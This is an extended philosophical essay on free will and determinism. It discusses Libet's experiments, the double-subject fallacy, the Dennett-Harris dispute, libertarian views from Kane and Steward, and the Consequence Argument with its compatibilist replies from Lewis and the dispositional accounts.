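The usual evidence for this claim comes from an experiment that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. It relied on an earlier discovery by Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke, which Maoz, Mudrik and colleagues describe in *On Reporting the Onset of the Intention to Move*. In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people making voluntary movements. When they lined up tens of recordings by the moment of movement and averaged them, they found a slow change in voltage, known as the readiness potential, that began about a second before the movement.

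Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. When they had not planned the movement, the brain activity called the readiness potential began on average about 550 milliseconds before it. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, roughly a third of a second after the brain activity began. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, although he thought people still had time to veto them.

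Saying that the brain decided before the person did is an example of what *Me & My Brain* (Mudrik and Maoz, 2014) calls the double-subject fallacy. The fallacy is to treat the brain and the whole person as two subjects who can be in different psychological states at once, as in "my brain knew before I did". This assumes that what a person's brain does is not something the person does. *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?* (Maoz, Sita and colleagues, 2019) lists Libet's 1983 paper among those that use such language, and describes the language as a "closet dualism" of self and brain. It also shows that the language is easy to remove. For example, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga wrote that the brain seems to know our decisions before we do, and the paper suggests saying instead that unconscious processes carry out decisions before we have conscious access to them.

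The new sentence no longer describes two deciders, but it is still disturbing. If Anna's decision was complete before she was aware of it, her conscious thinking may have come too late to influence it. That would matter to anyone who thinks responsible agents must sometimes make their decisions consciously, even if they aren't a dualist.

Later work gives reason to doubt that Libet's result shows the decision came early. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 2012 that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity help to determine when they move. In their model, activity drifts up and down until it crosses a threshold, and then the movement follows. When researchers average only the stretches of activity that led to a movement, lined up by when the movement began, they get a gradual rise that looks like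 the readiness potential. On this interpretation, the decision occurs when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the time when people report the urge, and the early part of the rise is not a decision.

The model removes the main reason for thinking that Libet had found a decision half a second before the movement, though it does not settle what part consciousness plays. His task also left out most of what Anna did at the station. She spent several minutes thinking about the rent and the owner, whereas his volunteers had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Maoz, Mudrik and two colleagues reported in 2019 that a readiness potential appeared when people made arbitrary choices between charities, but was absent when their choice determined which charity would receive a large donation.

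Maoz, Sita and colleagues also tested whether double-subject language makes people more lenient. Participants read about Jim, whose car had struck a man, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that Jim was guilty of assault with intent to kill. In one version, Jim's brain "makes him have aggressive feelings" and he struggles with his brain. In the other, he has the feelings and struggles with himself. Among 609 participants, the first wording lowered the average rating from 4.56 to 4.28. But a second experiment, with 1,794 people and a different story, found no effect. Neither did an exact repetition of the first experiment with 1,810 people, where the averages were 4.09 and 4.15 and the data favoured the absence of an effect by about fifteen to one. The researchers concede that their wording may have been too subtle. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that dualist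 wording is enough to make people excuse someone, so the fallacy may have little influence on blame even if it is bad reasoning.

### "My desires pushed me"

If Anna's concern for the owner caused her to return the wallet, the thought that she was merely passive depends on an unstated premise, that she is something separate from her desires, on which they act. Hobart rejected this premise when he called the self "the wishing self".

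The inference holds for some people, such as Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but his desire for the drug overpowers another of his desires, which is not to take it. To conclude that *all* of someone's desires overpower her, one has to imagine a self with no desires, and it is hard to see what such a self would want to do instead.

Sam Harris asks in his book *Free Will* (2012) what tools he could use to influence his desires, other than more desires. Dennett replies that other desires are enough to start with. Someone who wants to be healthier can get rid of the sweets in her house today because she expects to want one tonight. Harris is right that she did not choose her concern for her health from a standpoint outside all her desires. This limits how much credit she can take, but it does not show that something else controls her.

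### "It would have happened whatever I chose"

This inference treats determinism as fatalism. It depends on the unstated premise that Anna's decision is not among the causes of the wallet's return. That premise seems plausible if one pictures physical events unfolding on their own while she decides somewhere outside them.

Dualism is one reason someone might leave the decision out of the causal chain. A person with no view about the self might also do so by confusing "this will happen" with "this will happen no matter what". Researchers have studied how often people think determinism bypasses their decisions, and whether this explains their judgments about freedom.

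### The dispute between Dennett and Harris

The exchange between Dennett and Harris is a good test of the diagnosis because Harris is not a dualist. He believes that the whole brain makes people who they are, and that even souls would not give us free will. Dennett nevertheless accuses him of keeping a separate self. Dennett's review first appeared in 2014, and Harris replied in February of that year.

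The charge rests on passages in which Harris calls himself the "conscious witness" of his experience. He writes that he had coffee one morning instead of tea because events in his brain, which he as the witness could not inspect or influence, made the choice for him. He adds that he no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex than he causes his heart to beat. Dennett answers that Harris's prefrontal cortex is part of Harris. He proposes testing Harris's sentence by replacing "I, as the conscious witness" with "my brain". The sentence then implies that Harris's brain cannot initiate events in his prefrontal cortex, which is plainly false. Dennett concludes that Harris "shrinks the me to a dimensionless point" and leaves it in the Cartesian Theatre, waiting for decisions that something else makes.

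Dennett also thinks the witness seems helpless because Harris looks at only one moment. A tennis player cannot influence how her brain selects a return once the serve is on its way, but she has trained for years to return serves well, so her strokes are still under her control. Similarly, what Anna thinks about now can change what she is inclined to choose later, even if she cannot inspect the mechanism.

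In his reply, *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) denies that he was offering a Cartesian theory of the mind and says he was only distinguishing what people experience from what they do not. Free will, as he understands it, is primarily a feeling of being the conscious source of one's thoughts and actions. If unconscious events cause all of these, the feeling is mistaken. Telling people that they also contain the unconscious causes does not make the feeling accurate, because that is a third-person fact about them and the feeling is a first-person one. Harris compares compatibilists to people who reassure believers in Atlantis that it is real and is in fact Sicily. Sicily exists, but it is not a civilisation that sank beneath the sea, which is what made Atlantis interesting.

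Dennett had anticipated some of this. He asks how Harris can call the popular picture of the self incoherent and also complain when someone replaces it with a better one. He points out that when people learned that the sun does not go round the earth, they corrected their idea of the sun rather than deciding there was no sun. Harris answers that free will is like the belief that the sun goes round the earth, not like the sun itself.

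Harris is right that someone can describe a Cartesian self in order to reject it, so talk of a witness does not by itself make him a dualist. But his argument supports the conclusion that the conscious witness is not in control, and he often writes as though it showed that the *person* is not in control. That follows only if the person is nothing more than the witness. Dennett's criticism is fair where Harris says that events in his brain made the choice for him, because Harris seems to be equating the person with the witness there, which he himself thinks is an illusion.

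The argument does not refute Harris's whole position, because parts of it do not depend on the witness. Harris asks us to consider the first moment a four-year-old exercises some control over herself. This control emerges from genes and environment, at a time and to a degree she did not choose, and whatever she later does with it follows by natural law. Harris concludes that it makes no sense to hate people for what they become, though it may make sense to lock them up. He also accepts that Austin, the golfer who missed his short putt, had a general ability to hole such putts, but he thinks that when we *blame* someone, it matters whether he could have done better in exactly those conditions. None of these claims requires the child or Austin to have a self outside the brain.

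Pereboom makes this clearer than Harris does. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), he agrees with Dennett that determined agents could shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways, so he is not treating "Me" and "Physics" as rivals. But he denies that these agents would have the control that free will requires. He thinks causing an action, even through one's own reasoning, is not enough to deserve blame for it.

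### The argument and its two readings

With the examples removed, the dualism diagnosis comes to this:

1. If determinism and physicalism are true, a physical process that was under way before Anna's birth leads by law to everything she does.
2. This would deprive her of control only if she were something separate from the process, so that it acted on her or in her place.
3. If physicalism is true, she is not separate from the process, because her deliberation is one stretch of it.
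4. So if determinism and physicalism are true, the process does not deprive her of control.
5. People who feel that it does must be picturing her as separate from it.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4, but step 5 does not follow from the others. It makes the psychological claim that a tacit dualism produces the intuition that determinism threatens agency, and so explains why people go wrong. Step 2 supports the logical claim that the arguments for incompatibilism need a dualist premise. Ryle, Dennett and Yudkowsky tend to present the two claims together, but either could be true without the other.

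Suppose first that step 4 is right and determinism takes nothing away from Anna. People might still feel threatened by it for reasons unrelated to dualism. Hume thought they were misled by the word "necessity", which suggests force. Dennett himself thinks they imagine the past as a puppeteer, which they could fear even if they believed that people are entirely physical.

The psychological claim also needs evidence independent of the intuition it is meant to explain. In the second experiment on double-subject language, only about 9 per cent of participants said that a person and her brain are separate. Defenders of the diagnosis can reasonably reply that the dualism is tacit, but if they count people as tacit dualists just because they find determinism threatening, no result could count against the claim. They need a separate way to detect tacit dualism, so that they can test whether the people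 who hold it are the ones who feel threatened.

Even good evidence of this kind would leave the logical claim open, because a belief that comes from an unreliable source can still be true. An incompatibilist argument depends on dualism if any of its premises becomes false or loses its support once we assume that Anna is wholly physical. The four inferences about physics, brains, desires and fate depend on dualism by this test. But they are among the easiest arguments to refute, and refuting them does not show that every other argument relies on the same premise.

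The Consequence Argument is a harder case. It starts from the claims that nobody now has any choice about the distant past or about the laws of nature, and neither claim is about what Anna is made of. If she is wholly physical, she is part of the process that leads to the wallet's return, but she is still not part of the state of the world in 1900, which was already sufficient for it. The argument would also apply to her if she had a soul governed by laws. Anyone who accepts step 2 therefore has to find a hidden dualist premise in the Consequence Argument or show that it fails for some other reason.

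## Incompatibilists who reject dualism

Peter van Inwagen, the best-known defender of the Consequence Argument, does not believe that people have souls. *Papers by Peter van Inwagen*, a list of his work, includes "The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism" (1975) and "A Materialist Ontology of the Human Person" (2007). As a Christian, he has had reason to consider whether people need souls, and Closer to Truth's *Van Inwagen's Christian Materialism and the Resurrection of the Dead* discusses how, on his view, God could raise people who are wholly material.

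A defender of the dualism diagnosis could say that van Inwagen has given up the doctrine of the soul but still pictures agency in dualist terms. If so, his argument should depend on that picture. The argument depends on the principle, quoted in course notes from the University of Notre Dame, that nobody has a choice about the inevitable consequences of things nobody has a choice about. This principle does not refer to souls or matter.

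Believing in souls does not produce the conflict either. A law-governed soul would raise the same worry as a law-governed brain, but a dualist who accepted Hume's definition of liberty could still call Anna free.

Incompatibilists who believe in free will must show that determinism would rule it out. They also have the harder task of explaining how a physical creature could have the control that determinism would take away, since van Inwagen himself notes that undetermined behaviour looks problematic too. Robert Kane and Helen Steward have both tried to explain this control without appealing to a soul.

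### Kane on torn decisions

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, bases his theory on ultimate responsibility for our own ends, which Dennett thinks we can do without. If Anna returned the wallet because she is honest, she must have helped make herself honest for her to be ultimately responsible. But like Luther, she can act freely from a settled character if earlier undetermined choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions, helped to form it.

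Self-forming actions happen when someone is torn between actions she has good reasons to take. At the station, Anna wants both to help the owner and to pay her rent. Kane suggests that such a conflict stirs up activity in the brain and makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in the neurons. Two networks of neurons, one tending towards each choice, compete and interfere with each other. Anna experiences this as effort and uncertainty, and nothing outside the brain settles her choice.

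The standard objection to this theory is the luck objection. Suppose God reset the world to the moment before Anna's decision and let it run again. She might return the wallet in one run and keep it in the other. Her reasons, her character and the strength of her efforts were the same in both runs until she decided, so nothing about her explains the different outcomes. Mele and others conclude that the difference is luck, and it is hard to see why Anna should get moral credit for luck.

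Kane has replied to this objection many times, notably in *Responsibility, Luck, and Chance* (Kane, 1999). He points out that chance does not always excuse people. In one of his examples, an angry man brings his arm down on a glass table, trying to break it, but undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he cannot escape blame by saying that it might not have, because he did what he was trying to do. Kane thinks that Anna is trying to make both choices at once, and that each effort hinders the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

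The table example is a good reply to the claim that chance always removes responsibility, but it is a doubtful model for Anna's decision. The man has one aim, and we would blame him for it even if the table survived. Anna has two opposed aims, and we want to know whether she controlled which one she acted on. Having both does not give her that control. It is also odd to describe someone making up her mind as trying to make both decisions, when she seems to be trying to find out which one to make. *On Robert Kane's Account of Self-Forming Actions* (Mansur 2019) concludes that a self-forming action still happens by chance and that the agent is therefore not responsible for it. If Kane says that Anna is responsible because earlier self-forming actions gave her these motives, the same question arises about those actions, and eventually about her first choices as a small child.

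Kane accepts that the indeterminism hinders each of Anna's efforts. He thinks it is worth having because, without it, her choice could only express a character that other things had given her. This is his answer to Hobart, who would ask what chance could add to her responsibility. The answer will persuade only people who already think that a responsible person must in some way be the ultimate source of their own ends, but one can think that without believing in a soul.

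### Steward on settling what happens

Steward (2016), in *Libertarianism as a Naturalistic Position*, notes that compatibilists often suspect libertarians of relying on religion, and replies that she is a libertarian and an atheist. She thinks libertarians invite suspicion by concentrating on human beings, because it would look like special pleading if only humans escaped determinism. She holds that determinism is incompatible with agency itself, in spiders and dogs as well as in people, and calls this view agency incompatibilism. It implies that determinism would also rule out moral responsibility, since only an agent can be responsible for anything.

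In *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Steward explains agency with a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it cannot do anything else. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, because she can raise it or not. Steward thinks that acting always involves a two-way power. An acid that eats into metal does not act in her sense, because it is not up to the acid whether the metal dissolves.

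Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, sets out her main argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An animal acts only if it settles something at the time, such as whether, when or how its leg will move.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, every matter was settled long before any animal existed.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever acts.

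This requires less openness than one might expect. Steward (2014) allows in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* that someone's character may make it inconceivable that she would choose differently. Anna, for example, may have been bound by her character to return the wallet. Steward requires only that nothing earlier made this particular walk, with its exact timing, speed and path, inevitable. Anna's reasons influence what she does, but she has to turn that influence into movement, and she settles some of the details herself. Steward's account therefore requires indeterminism in every step of Anna's walk, whereas Kane's requires it in a few difficult decisions.

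One of Steward's examples is a jumping spider of the genus *Portia*, which two biologists watched in an Australian rainforest. The spider tried to lure another spider from the centre of its web and failed. The *Portia* then disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. Its goal was instinctive, but Steward thinks that the spider settled on the means itself. Frankfurt had asked why a rabbit could not perform Chisholm's miracle when it moves its leg. Steward in effect answers that the rabbit does have this power, and that the power is not miraculous.

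*Portia*'s hunt is good evidence of planning, but not of indeterminism, since a deterministic program can also compare routes and choose one. Steward grants that physics leaves open whether animals work deterministically. In the interview *Free Will* (Steward and Law 2023), she says that her body is subject to physical laws, but that these may only constrain what she does without determining it. She thinks people believe otherwise because they generalise from planets, which are unusually regular. If someone lets go of a banknote in St Mark's Square, the known laws and the wind speed give at best a range of probabilities for where it will land. The example is a fair warning against hasty generalisation, but it does not show that determinism is false, because an outcome that nobody can predict may still be determined, as with Hoefer's billiard table.

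The theory does not require anything to enter the physical world from outside. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, describes agent causation as a whole animal influencing its own parts, entirely through changes in those parts. She admits that it is hard to explain how a whole could do this if its parts are already responding to one another.

Clarke objects that "settle" is ambiguous. He imagines reading about the Kennedy assassination and making up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He thereby settles what he believes, because his mind was not made up before. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past were also sufficient for him to reach that belief, so they settled the matter in another sense, but he still settled it in the first. The argument works only if agency requires settling matters that nothing earlier was sufficient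 to fix, and ordinary talk of settling things does not show that it does.

Steward concedes that she cannot separate the two senses just by adding "at the time". She replies that what our concept of agency includes is an empirical question, and argues from developmental psychology and common intuitions that it includes the stronger sense. She does not claim this evidence is conclusive.

Steward makes another concession that seems to count against her. She says that if scientists produced a serious case for determinism, she would immediately accept that agency incompatibilism was mistaken, rather than conclude that no animal had ever acted. Most people would probably react the same way, which suggests that indeterminism is not part of what we mean by agency. Steward thinks this discovery is about as likely as finding out that she is a brain in a vat, but her reaction would be evidence about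 the concept of agency however unlikely the discovery is.

Steward also argues against a narrower thesis than determinism as philosophers usually define it. In *Libertarianism in Disguise*, she calls the usual definition, in terms of entailment, "anaemic". If laws only summarise what happens, as many followers of Hume think, then the past and the laws can entail that Anna returns the wallet without constraining her. She thinks only laws that constrain events would threaten free will.

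### Starting from an indeterministic universe

In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that philosophers should stop organising the subject around determinism, because it is false of both atoms and brains. They also think libertarians such as Kane have conceded too much to it. On the usual libertarian picture, which they call "determinism-plus-randomness", events in the brain unfold deterministically except when a random quantum event interrupts them. The luck objection is then hard to avoid, because the random event seems to settle the decision.

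They propose "pervasive indefiniteness" instead. A typical real number has infinitely many digits that follow no pattern, so an exactly defined position would contain infinite information. They argue that no finite region of space can hold that much, and conclude that physical quantities must be slightly indefinite. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect its large-scale behaviour. They cite simulations of three black holes orbiting one another, whose outcome depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, which they take to be the smallest possible division of space. They argue that brains are chaotic too, so a brain's state always leaves several futures open, even without a special quantum event.

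If they are right, Anna does not need to find a gap in a deterministic process. Physics permits her to do countless things, and the puzzle is how she manages to do the one she wants. Potter and colleagues think that the way an organism is organised constrains what its parts do and so gives it control. They leave the details to a companion paper.

Potter and colleagues' case against determinism is less secure than they suggest. They assume that quantum uncertainty and the collapse of the quantum state are real features of the world, which deterministic interpretations such as Bohm's deny. Their argument about infinite information is a proposal about what physical quantities are, and no experiment has established it. But they are right that compatibilists seldom ask whether their accounts would work in an indeterministic world. If brains are as indeterministic as Potter and colleagues think,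 Frankfurt and Dennett too need to explain how people control what they do.

### Whether agent causation must be Cartesian

Kane explains free choices in terms of events in the brain. Chisholm's rival theory, agent causation, holds that the agent herself is the cause. Owen Flanagan calls it "the Cartesian view of free will" in *The Problem of the Soul* (2002). Chisholm made the label tempting by writing that each of us, when we act, is a "prime mover unmoved". *Flanagan and Cartesian free will* (Lemos 2006) defends the theory against four of Flanagan's arguments.

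Flanagan argues that if nothing constrains a free choice, reasons do not constrain it, although they seem to. Lemos answers with the example of Rosa, who has been admitted to an expensive private college, a state university and a community college. The cost and her hatred of snobs make it impossible for her to choose the private college, but she could still be an uncaused cause when she chooses between the other two.

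Flanagan also says that an uncaused choice would be made for no reason, and so would not be rational. Lemos replies that Rosa chooses the state university because it is affordable and teaches well. He denies that acting for a reason means that the reason causes the action.

Flanagan also argues that people with Cartesian free will would have to choose all their own virtues and principles, when in fact people learn them from others. Lemos accepts that genes and upbringing may supply almost all of a person's desires and principles. In his view, the person considers these when deciding, but they need not determine the decision.

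Finally, Flanagan thinks the theory is harmful because it encourages people to blame wrongdoers and ignore poverty and discrimination. Lemos replies that one can believe poverty strengthens people's desire to steal, and support programmes to reduce poverty, while still holding that people can resist that desire.

These replies mostly succeed, because Flanagan is attacking a chooser with no history and no limits, and agent causationists need not believe in one. But Rosa also had reasons to choose the community college, and nothing explains why she acted on the others. This is the luck objection again, and giving Rosa a soul would not remove it. Lemos sees that opponents will raise it, and he concedes that agent causation may be false. His main evidence for agent causation is our sense that we could have decided either way, but Hume thought he could explain that sense without supposing it was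 true.

Like Descartes's view, agent causation exempts the agent's choice from determination by earlier events. But it does not say what the agent is made of, and for Steward the agent is an animal. The theory therefore requires an unusual kind of causation but no unusual substance. A physicalist may find this causation as hard to believe in as an immaterial soul, but has to argue against it directly rather than dismiss it as dualism.

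### Mechanism as a Cartesian idea

Steward thinks her opponents are often the ones who have kept part of Descartes's view. Descartes thought that animals were machines, like a mechanical statue of Neptune that threatened visitors with its trident when they stepped on a hidden button, only far more splendid. He thought humans differed from animals in having souls. Most philosophers have since given up the soul, but Steward argues that many of them still see animals as machines and now see humans that way too.

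The causal theory of action explains Anna's walk as bodily movements caused by her beliefs and desires. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, likewise calls this theory a relic of Descartes's division of people into a mental part and a physical part. The division remains even when states of the brain replace states of the soul.

The charge is fair against anyone who argues that because Anna is made of cells, she is only a place where chemical reactions happen. That argument assumes that physical things are passive, which is Descartes's idea rather than a finding about brains. But compatibilists need not assume this. Dennett's main point against Malcolm was that a creature can be a mechanism and also act for reasons. *Fear of Mechanism*, a compatibilist essay, likewise argues that determinism gives us everything we need to support our ethical intuitions.

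A compatibilist can accept most of Steward's criticisms. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) agrees with her that we should reject the causal theory of action and the idea that causes always work from the bottom up, but finds no reason to conclude that agency is incompatible with determinism. Clarke explains that this is possible because determinism does not say that only events are causes, or that animals do not move themselves. In *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation* (2014), Beebee also thinks that Steward needs a stronger argument that agency and determinism are incompatible.

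Steward answers that if determinism were true, earlier events would make whatever an animal contributed inevitable, so the contribution would come from those events and not truly from the animal. This worry about the source of our actions does not depend on thinking of matter as clockwork, and compatibilists cannot answer it just by saying that people are physical.

### The origin of a belief and its truth

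Steward and the defenders of the dualism diagnosis both try to explain their opponents' views by saying where those views came from. How relevant these explanations are depends on the opponents' reasons for their views. Suppose a traveller believes it is noon because the station clock shows noon, and then learns that the clock has stopped. It may still be noon, but she no longer has a reason to think so unless she has also just checked her watch.

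Part of Steward's case against determinism rests on an intuition. She writes that she could not bring herself to believe that the laws and the initial state of the universe fixed every movement of every wandering animal. If psychologists showed that people have this intuition only because they imagine a small soul inside the animal, the intuition would no longer be evidence against determinism. Steward could not dismiss such a finding as irrelevant, because she herself uses developmental psychology to establish what our concept of agency contains.

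Van Inwagen's incompatibilism, by contrast, does not seem to come from wanting it to be true. In a passage reprinted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, he regrets that free will is incompatible with determinism and says things would be much simpler if compatibilism were true. He might still be relying on a dualist picture without knowing it. But he has given an argument, and learning that he relied on such a picture would not show which of its premises is false.

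## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

The Consequence Argument is the best-known attempt to prove that a determined agent could never have done otherwise. If determinism is true, Anna's return of the wallet followed from the laws of nature and the remote past. She has no say over either, so it seems she had no say over what followed from them. Van Inwagen compares a person making a decision to a traveller at a fork in the road. If his argument succeeds, travellers in a deterministic world can take only the branch they do take.

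### The argument line by line

Van Inwagen gave three versions of the argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), and philosophers mostly discuss the third. It uses a "no choice" operator, N. Np means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. The argument relies on two rules for N:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

According to Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as the fact that triangles have three sides. To illustrate Beta, suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun will one day go dark, and nobody has a choice about whether the Earth will freeze if it does. Then it seems that nobody has a choice about whether the Earth will freeze.

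Let Q be "Anna returns the wallet", and let L be the laws of nature. P must now describe the world before there were any people, because people alive in 1900 did have choices about some of what happened that year. The argument then runs:

1. □((P ∧ L) → Q) (determinism)
2. □(P → (L → Q)) (from 1, by logic)
3. N(P → (L → Q)) (from 2, by Alpha)
4. NP (premise: the past is fixed)
5. N(L → Q) (from 3 and 4, by Beta)
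6. NL (premise: the laws are fixed)
7. NQ (from 5 and 6, by Beta)

Line 2 rearranges line 1. If P and L together entail Q, then P alone entails that Q is true if L is. That is a necessary truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Nobody has a choice about the remote past either, so by Beta nobody has a choice about whether the laws lead to Anna's returning the wallet. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so by Beta again nobody, including Anna, had a choice about whether she returned it. Q could describe any other human action, so if determinism is true, nobody ever has a choice about what anyone does.

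### The coin that nobody tossed

*When the Will is Free* describes an incompatibilist who thinks that nobody could reasonably doubt Alpha or the two premises, and that the argument's soundness therefore depends on whether Beta is valid. Van Inwagen's original version of Beta is invalid, as Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996. They derived from Alpha and Beta the principle that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. The derivation starts from a truth of logic, □(p → (q → (p ∧ q))). Alpha then gives N(p → (q → (p ∧ q))). From this, Beta and Np give N(q → (p ∧ q)), and Beta and Nq give N(p ∧ q).

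But this principle is false. Suppose Sally has a coin that she could toss but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true because she doesn't toss the coin. She can't control how a tossed coin lands, so she has no choice about p and no choice about q. Yet she does have a choice about whether p and q are both true, because tossing the coin would have made one of them false. At least one of the two rules must therefore be invalid. Jack Spencer has offered a counterexample to Alpha, but most philosophers think the invalid rule is Beta.

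Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he repaired the argument by redefining N. Roughly, Np now means that p is true and would have stayed true whichever of the actions available to them people had taken, and however chance events had then turned out. Sally was able to toss the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so Np is false and the counterexample fails. Beta is valid on the new definition because if p and "if p then q" both hold in every outcome that people's available actions might have had, q must hold in all of them too.

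The repair saves the rule by strengthening the premises. NP now means that nobody was able to do anything that would have required a different past, rather than only that nobody can alter the past. A compatibilist who thinks Anna could have kept the wallet has to say that, if she had, either the past or the laws would have been different, and so has reason to reject one of the premises.

### If the past had been different

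Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, follow Fischer in calling philosophers who reject line 4 "multiple pasts compatibilists". These philosophers think that Anna was able to keep the wallet, and that if she had kept it, the past would have been different all along. They don't think that she could have *changed* the past by replacing one history with another.

If P and L entail Q, then L and the falsity of Q entail the falsity of P. P could describe any earlier moment, so if Q had been false and the laws unchanged, every earlier moment would have been different. Cian Dorr, who defends this view, thinks the differences could be microscopic. The dinosaurs would still have died out and Anna would still have been behind on her rent, but some particles would always have been in slightly different places.

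An example in Fischer's *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994) seems to support this view. An old sailor telephones the weather service at nine each morning, and goes sailing at noon if the forecast is good but never if it is bad. He is being sensible and has no phobia of storms. Today the forecast was bad, so he stays ashore. It is natural to say that he could have gone sailing, even though the forecast at nine would have been good if he had. This doesn't give him power over forecasts. An incompatibilist can reply that if the sailor really could have gone, he could have gone despite the bad forecast.

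Fischer offers another example in support of line 4. Sam saw a boy slip on an icy pavement and hurt himself badly. Sam is so upset that he would go skating today only if the accident had not happened. It would be absurd for him to reason that he ought to go skating because then the boy would be unhurt. Fischer concludes that when we ask what someone can do, we should hold the past fixed. But Sam's reasoning could also be absurd because skating would not *bring about* the boy's safety, and so that safety is no reason to skate. Someone who rejects line 4 can accept this explanation, so the example does not prove that Sam is unable to go skating.

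Rejecting line 4 is still counterintuitive. Most people think that what they can do now depends on what has already happened, so it is strange to say that Anna was able to do something she would have done only if the world had been different before there was life on Earth.

### If a law had been broken

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), David Lewis avoided most of this strangeness by keeping nearly all of the past and varying the laws. On his view, if Anna had kept the wallet, history would have been exactly as it was until shortly before her decision. Then a tiny event that our laws rule out, such as a few extra neurons firing, would have happened, and she would have decided to keep the money. Lewis called this event a "divergence miracle". It would not have violated the laws of its own world, because those laws would have been slightly different from ours.

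This seems to give Anna the power to work miracles. Lewis replied by distinguishing two claims:

(Weak) Anna was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.

(Strong) Anna was able to break a law, by doing something that would itself have been a law-breaking event or would have caused one.

Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the ability the strong claim describes. Lewis agreed that nobody has it. But putting a wallet in one's pocket does not break a law of physics or cause anything else to break one. If Anna had done it, the law-breaking event would have come before her decision and helped to cause it. So Lewis accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one.

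The Consequence Argument then faces a dilemma. If having a choice about the laws requires only the ability in the weak claim, Anna has such a choice and line 6 is false. If it requires the ability in the strong claim, line 6 is true but the last step fails, because Anna could have made Q false by keeping the wallet even though she could not have made L false directly.

One difficulty for Lewis is that the miracle must come before Anna's decision. If the decision itself were the miracle, she would have broken a law by deciding differently. But if the miracle comes earlier, then, as Cyr and Gilley note, a short stretch of the past must be different as well as the laws. Another difficulty is that Anna cannot produce this earlier event. An incompatibilist may say that she is like a prisoner who could leave her cell if the lock miraculously fell apart. The comparison is not quite fair, because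 the prisoner would fail if she tried to leave, whereas nothing would have stopped Anna from keeping the wallet if she had decided to. But this is again the liberty that Hume described, and it leaves open whether she could have made that decision.

Hume's view of necessity gives some support to Lewis's reply. In "Humean Compatibilism" (2002), Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele consider what follows if laws are only regularities. L is then a summary of everything that ever happens, including Anna's walk to the owner's house, so it is no surprise that L and P entail her walk. If she had kept the wallet, a slightly different summary would have been correct. The laws no more force her to return it than the published results of an election force people to vote as they did.

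On this view, Anna still can't throw a stone faster than light, because her arm is too weak. This answers the objection that the view gives people too much power by making the speed limit on light only a regularity and so, apparently, up to us. The more serious problem is that many philosophers don't believe laws are mere summaries. They think laws explain why events happen as they do, which a summary of those events seems unable to do. Steward, an incompatibilist, agrees that Humean laws would not threaten freedom, so Beebee and Mele's reply moves the dispute to what laws are. Lewis also thought that laws depend on regularities in this way, but his distinction between the weak and strong claims does not require it.

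### Abilities as dispositions

Lewis says what would have been different if Anna had kept the wallet, but not what makes it true that she was *able* to keep it. The conditional analysis was meant to explain this but failed. In the 2000s, Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara suggested that abilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a vase or the solubility of sugar. On Fara's version, as List (2011) roughly puts it in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, an agent can do otherwise if she has the disposition to do otherwise when she tries to in suitable circumstances.

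Dispositions are useful to compatibilists because things can have them without ever displaying them. A lump of sugar that never gets wet is still soluble, even if determinism is true and it was always going to stay dry. If abilities are dispositions, Anna can likewise have an ability that she was never going to use.

Dispositions are also more complicated than simple conditionals. A vase wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it, because the foam "masks" its fragility. A conditional can also be true when the disposition is missing, as with Danielle and the blond puppy. For Vihvelin, the ability to choose consists of dispositions to respond to reasons, and Danielle lacks these where blond dogs are concerned.

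Smith uses a similar idea to distinguish weakness from compulsion. He asks how a person who gives in to temptation would have responded in a range of slightly different situations. If she would have resisted in many of them, she was weak, because she had the capacity to resist and failed to use it. If she would have resisted in none of them, she lacked the capacity and was compelled. The chess program that could have castled passes this kind of test, and the one with the bug fails.

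List thinks that these accounts make it too easy to have an ability. He describes a pianist who is disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes in an audition. She has the general ability to play it, but we may doubt that she can play it there and then. He also uses an argument from Keith Lehrer. Suppose that Anna doesn't try to keep the wallet, and that if she doesn't try, she can't keep it. It follows that she can't keep it, but it doesn't seem to follow that she lacks the disposition to keep it when she tries. List concludes that "can" must mean something more than having a disposition. This argument is not convincing, because the second supposition also contains "can". If "can" refers to a disposition there, the supposition means that Anna lacks the disposition whenever she isn't trying, and it does follow that she lacks it.

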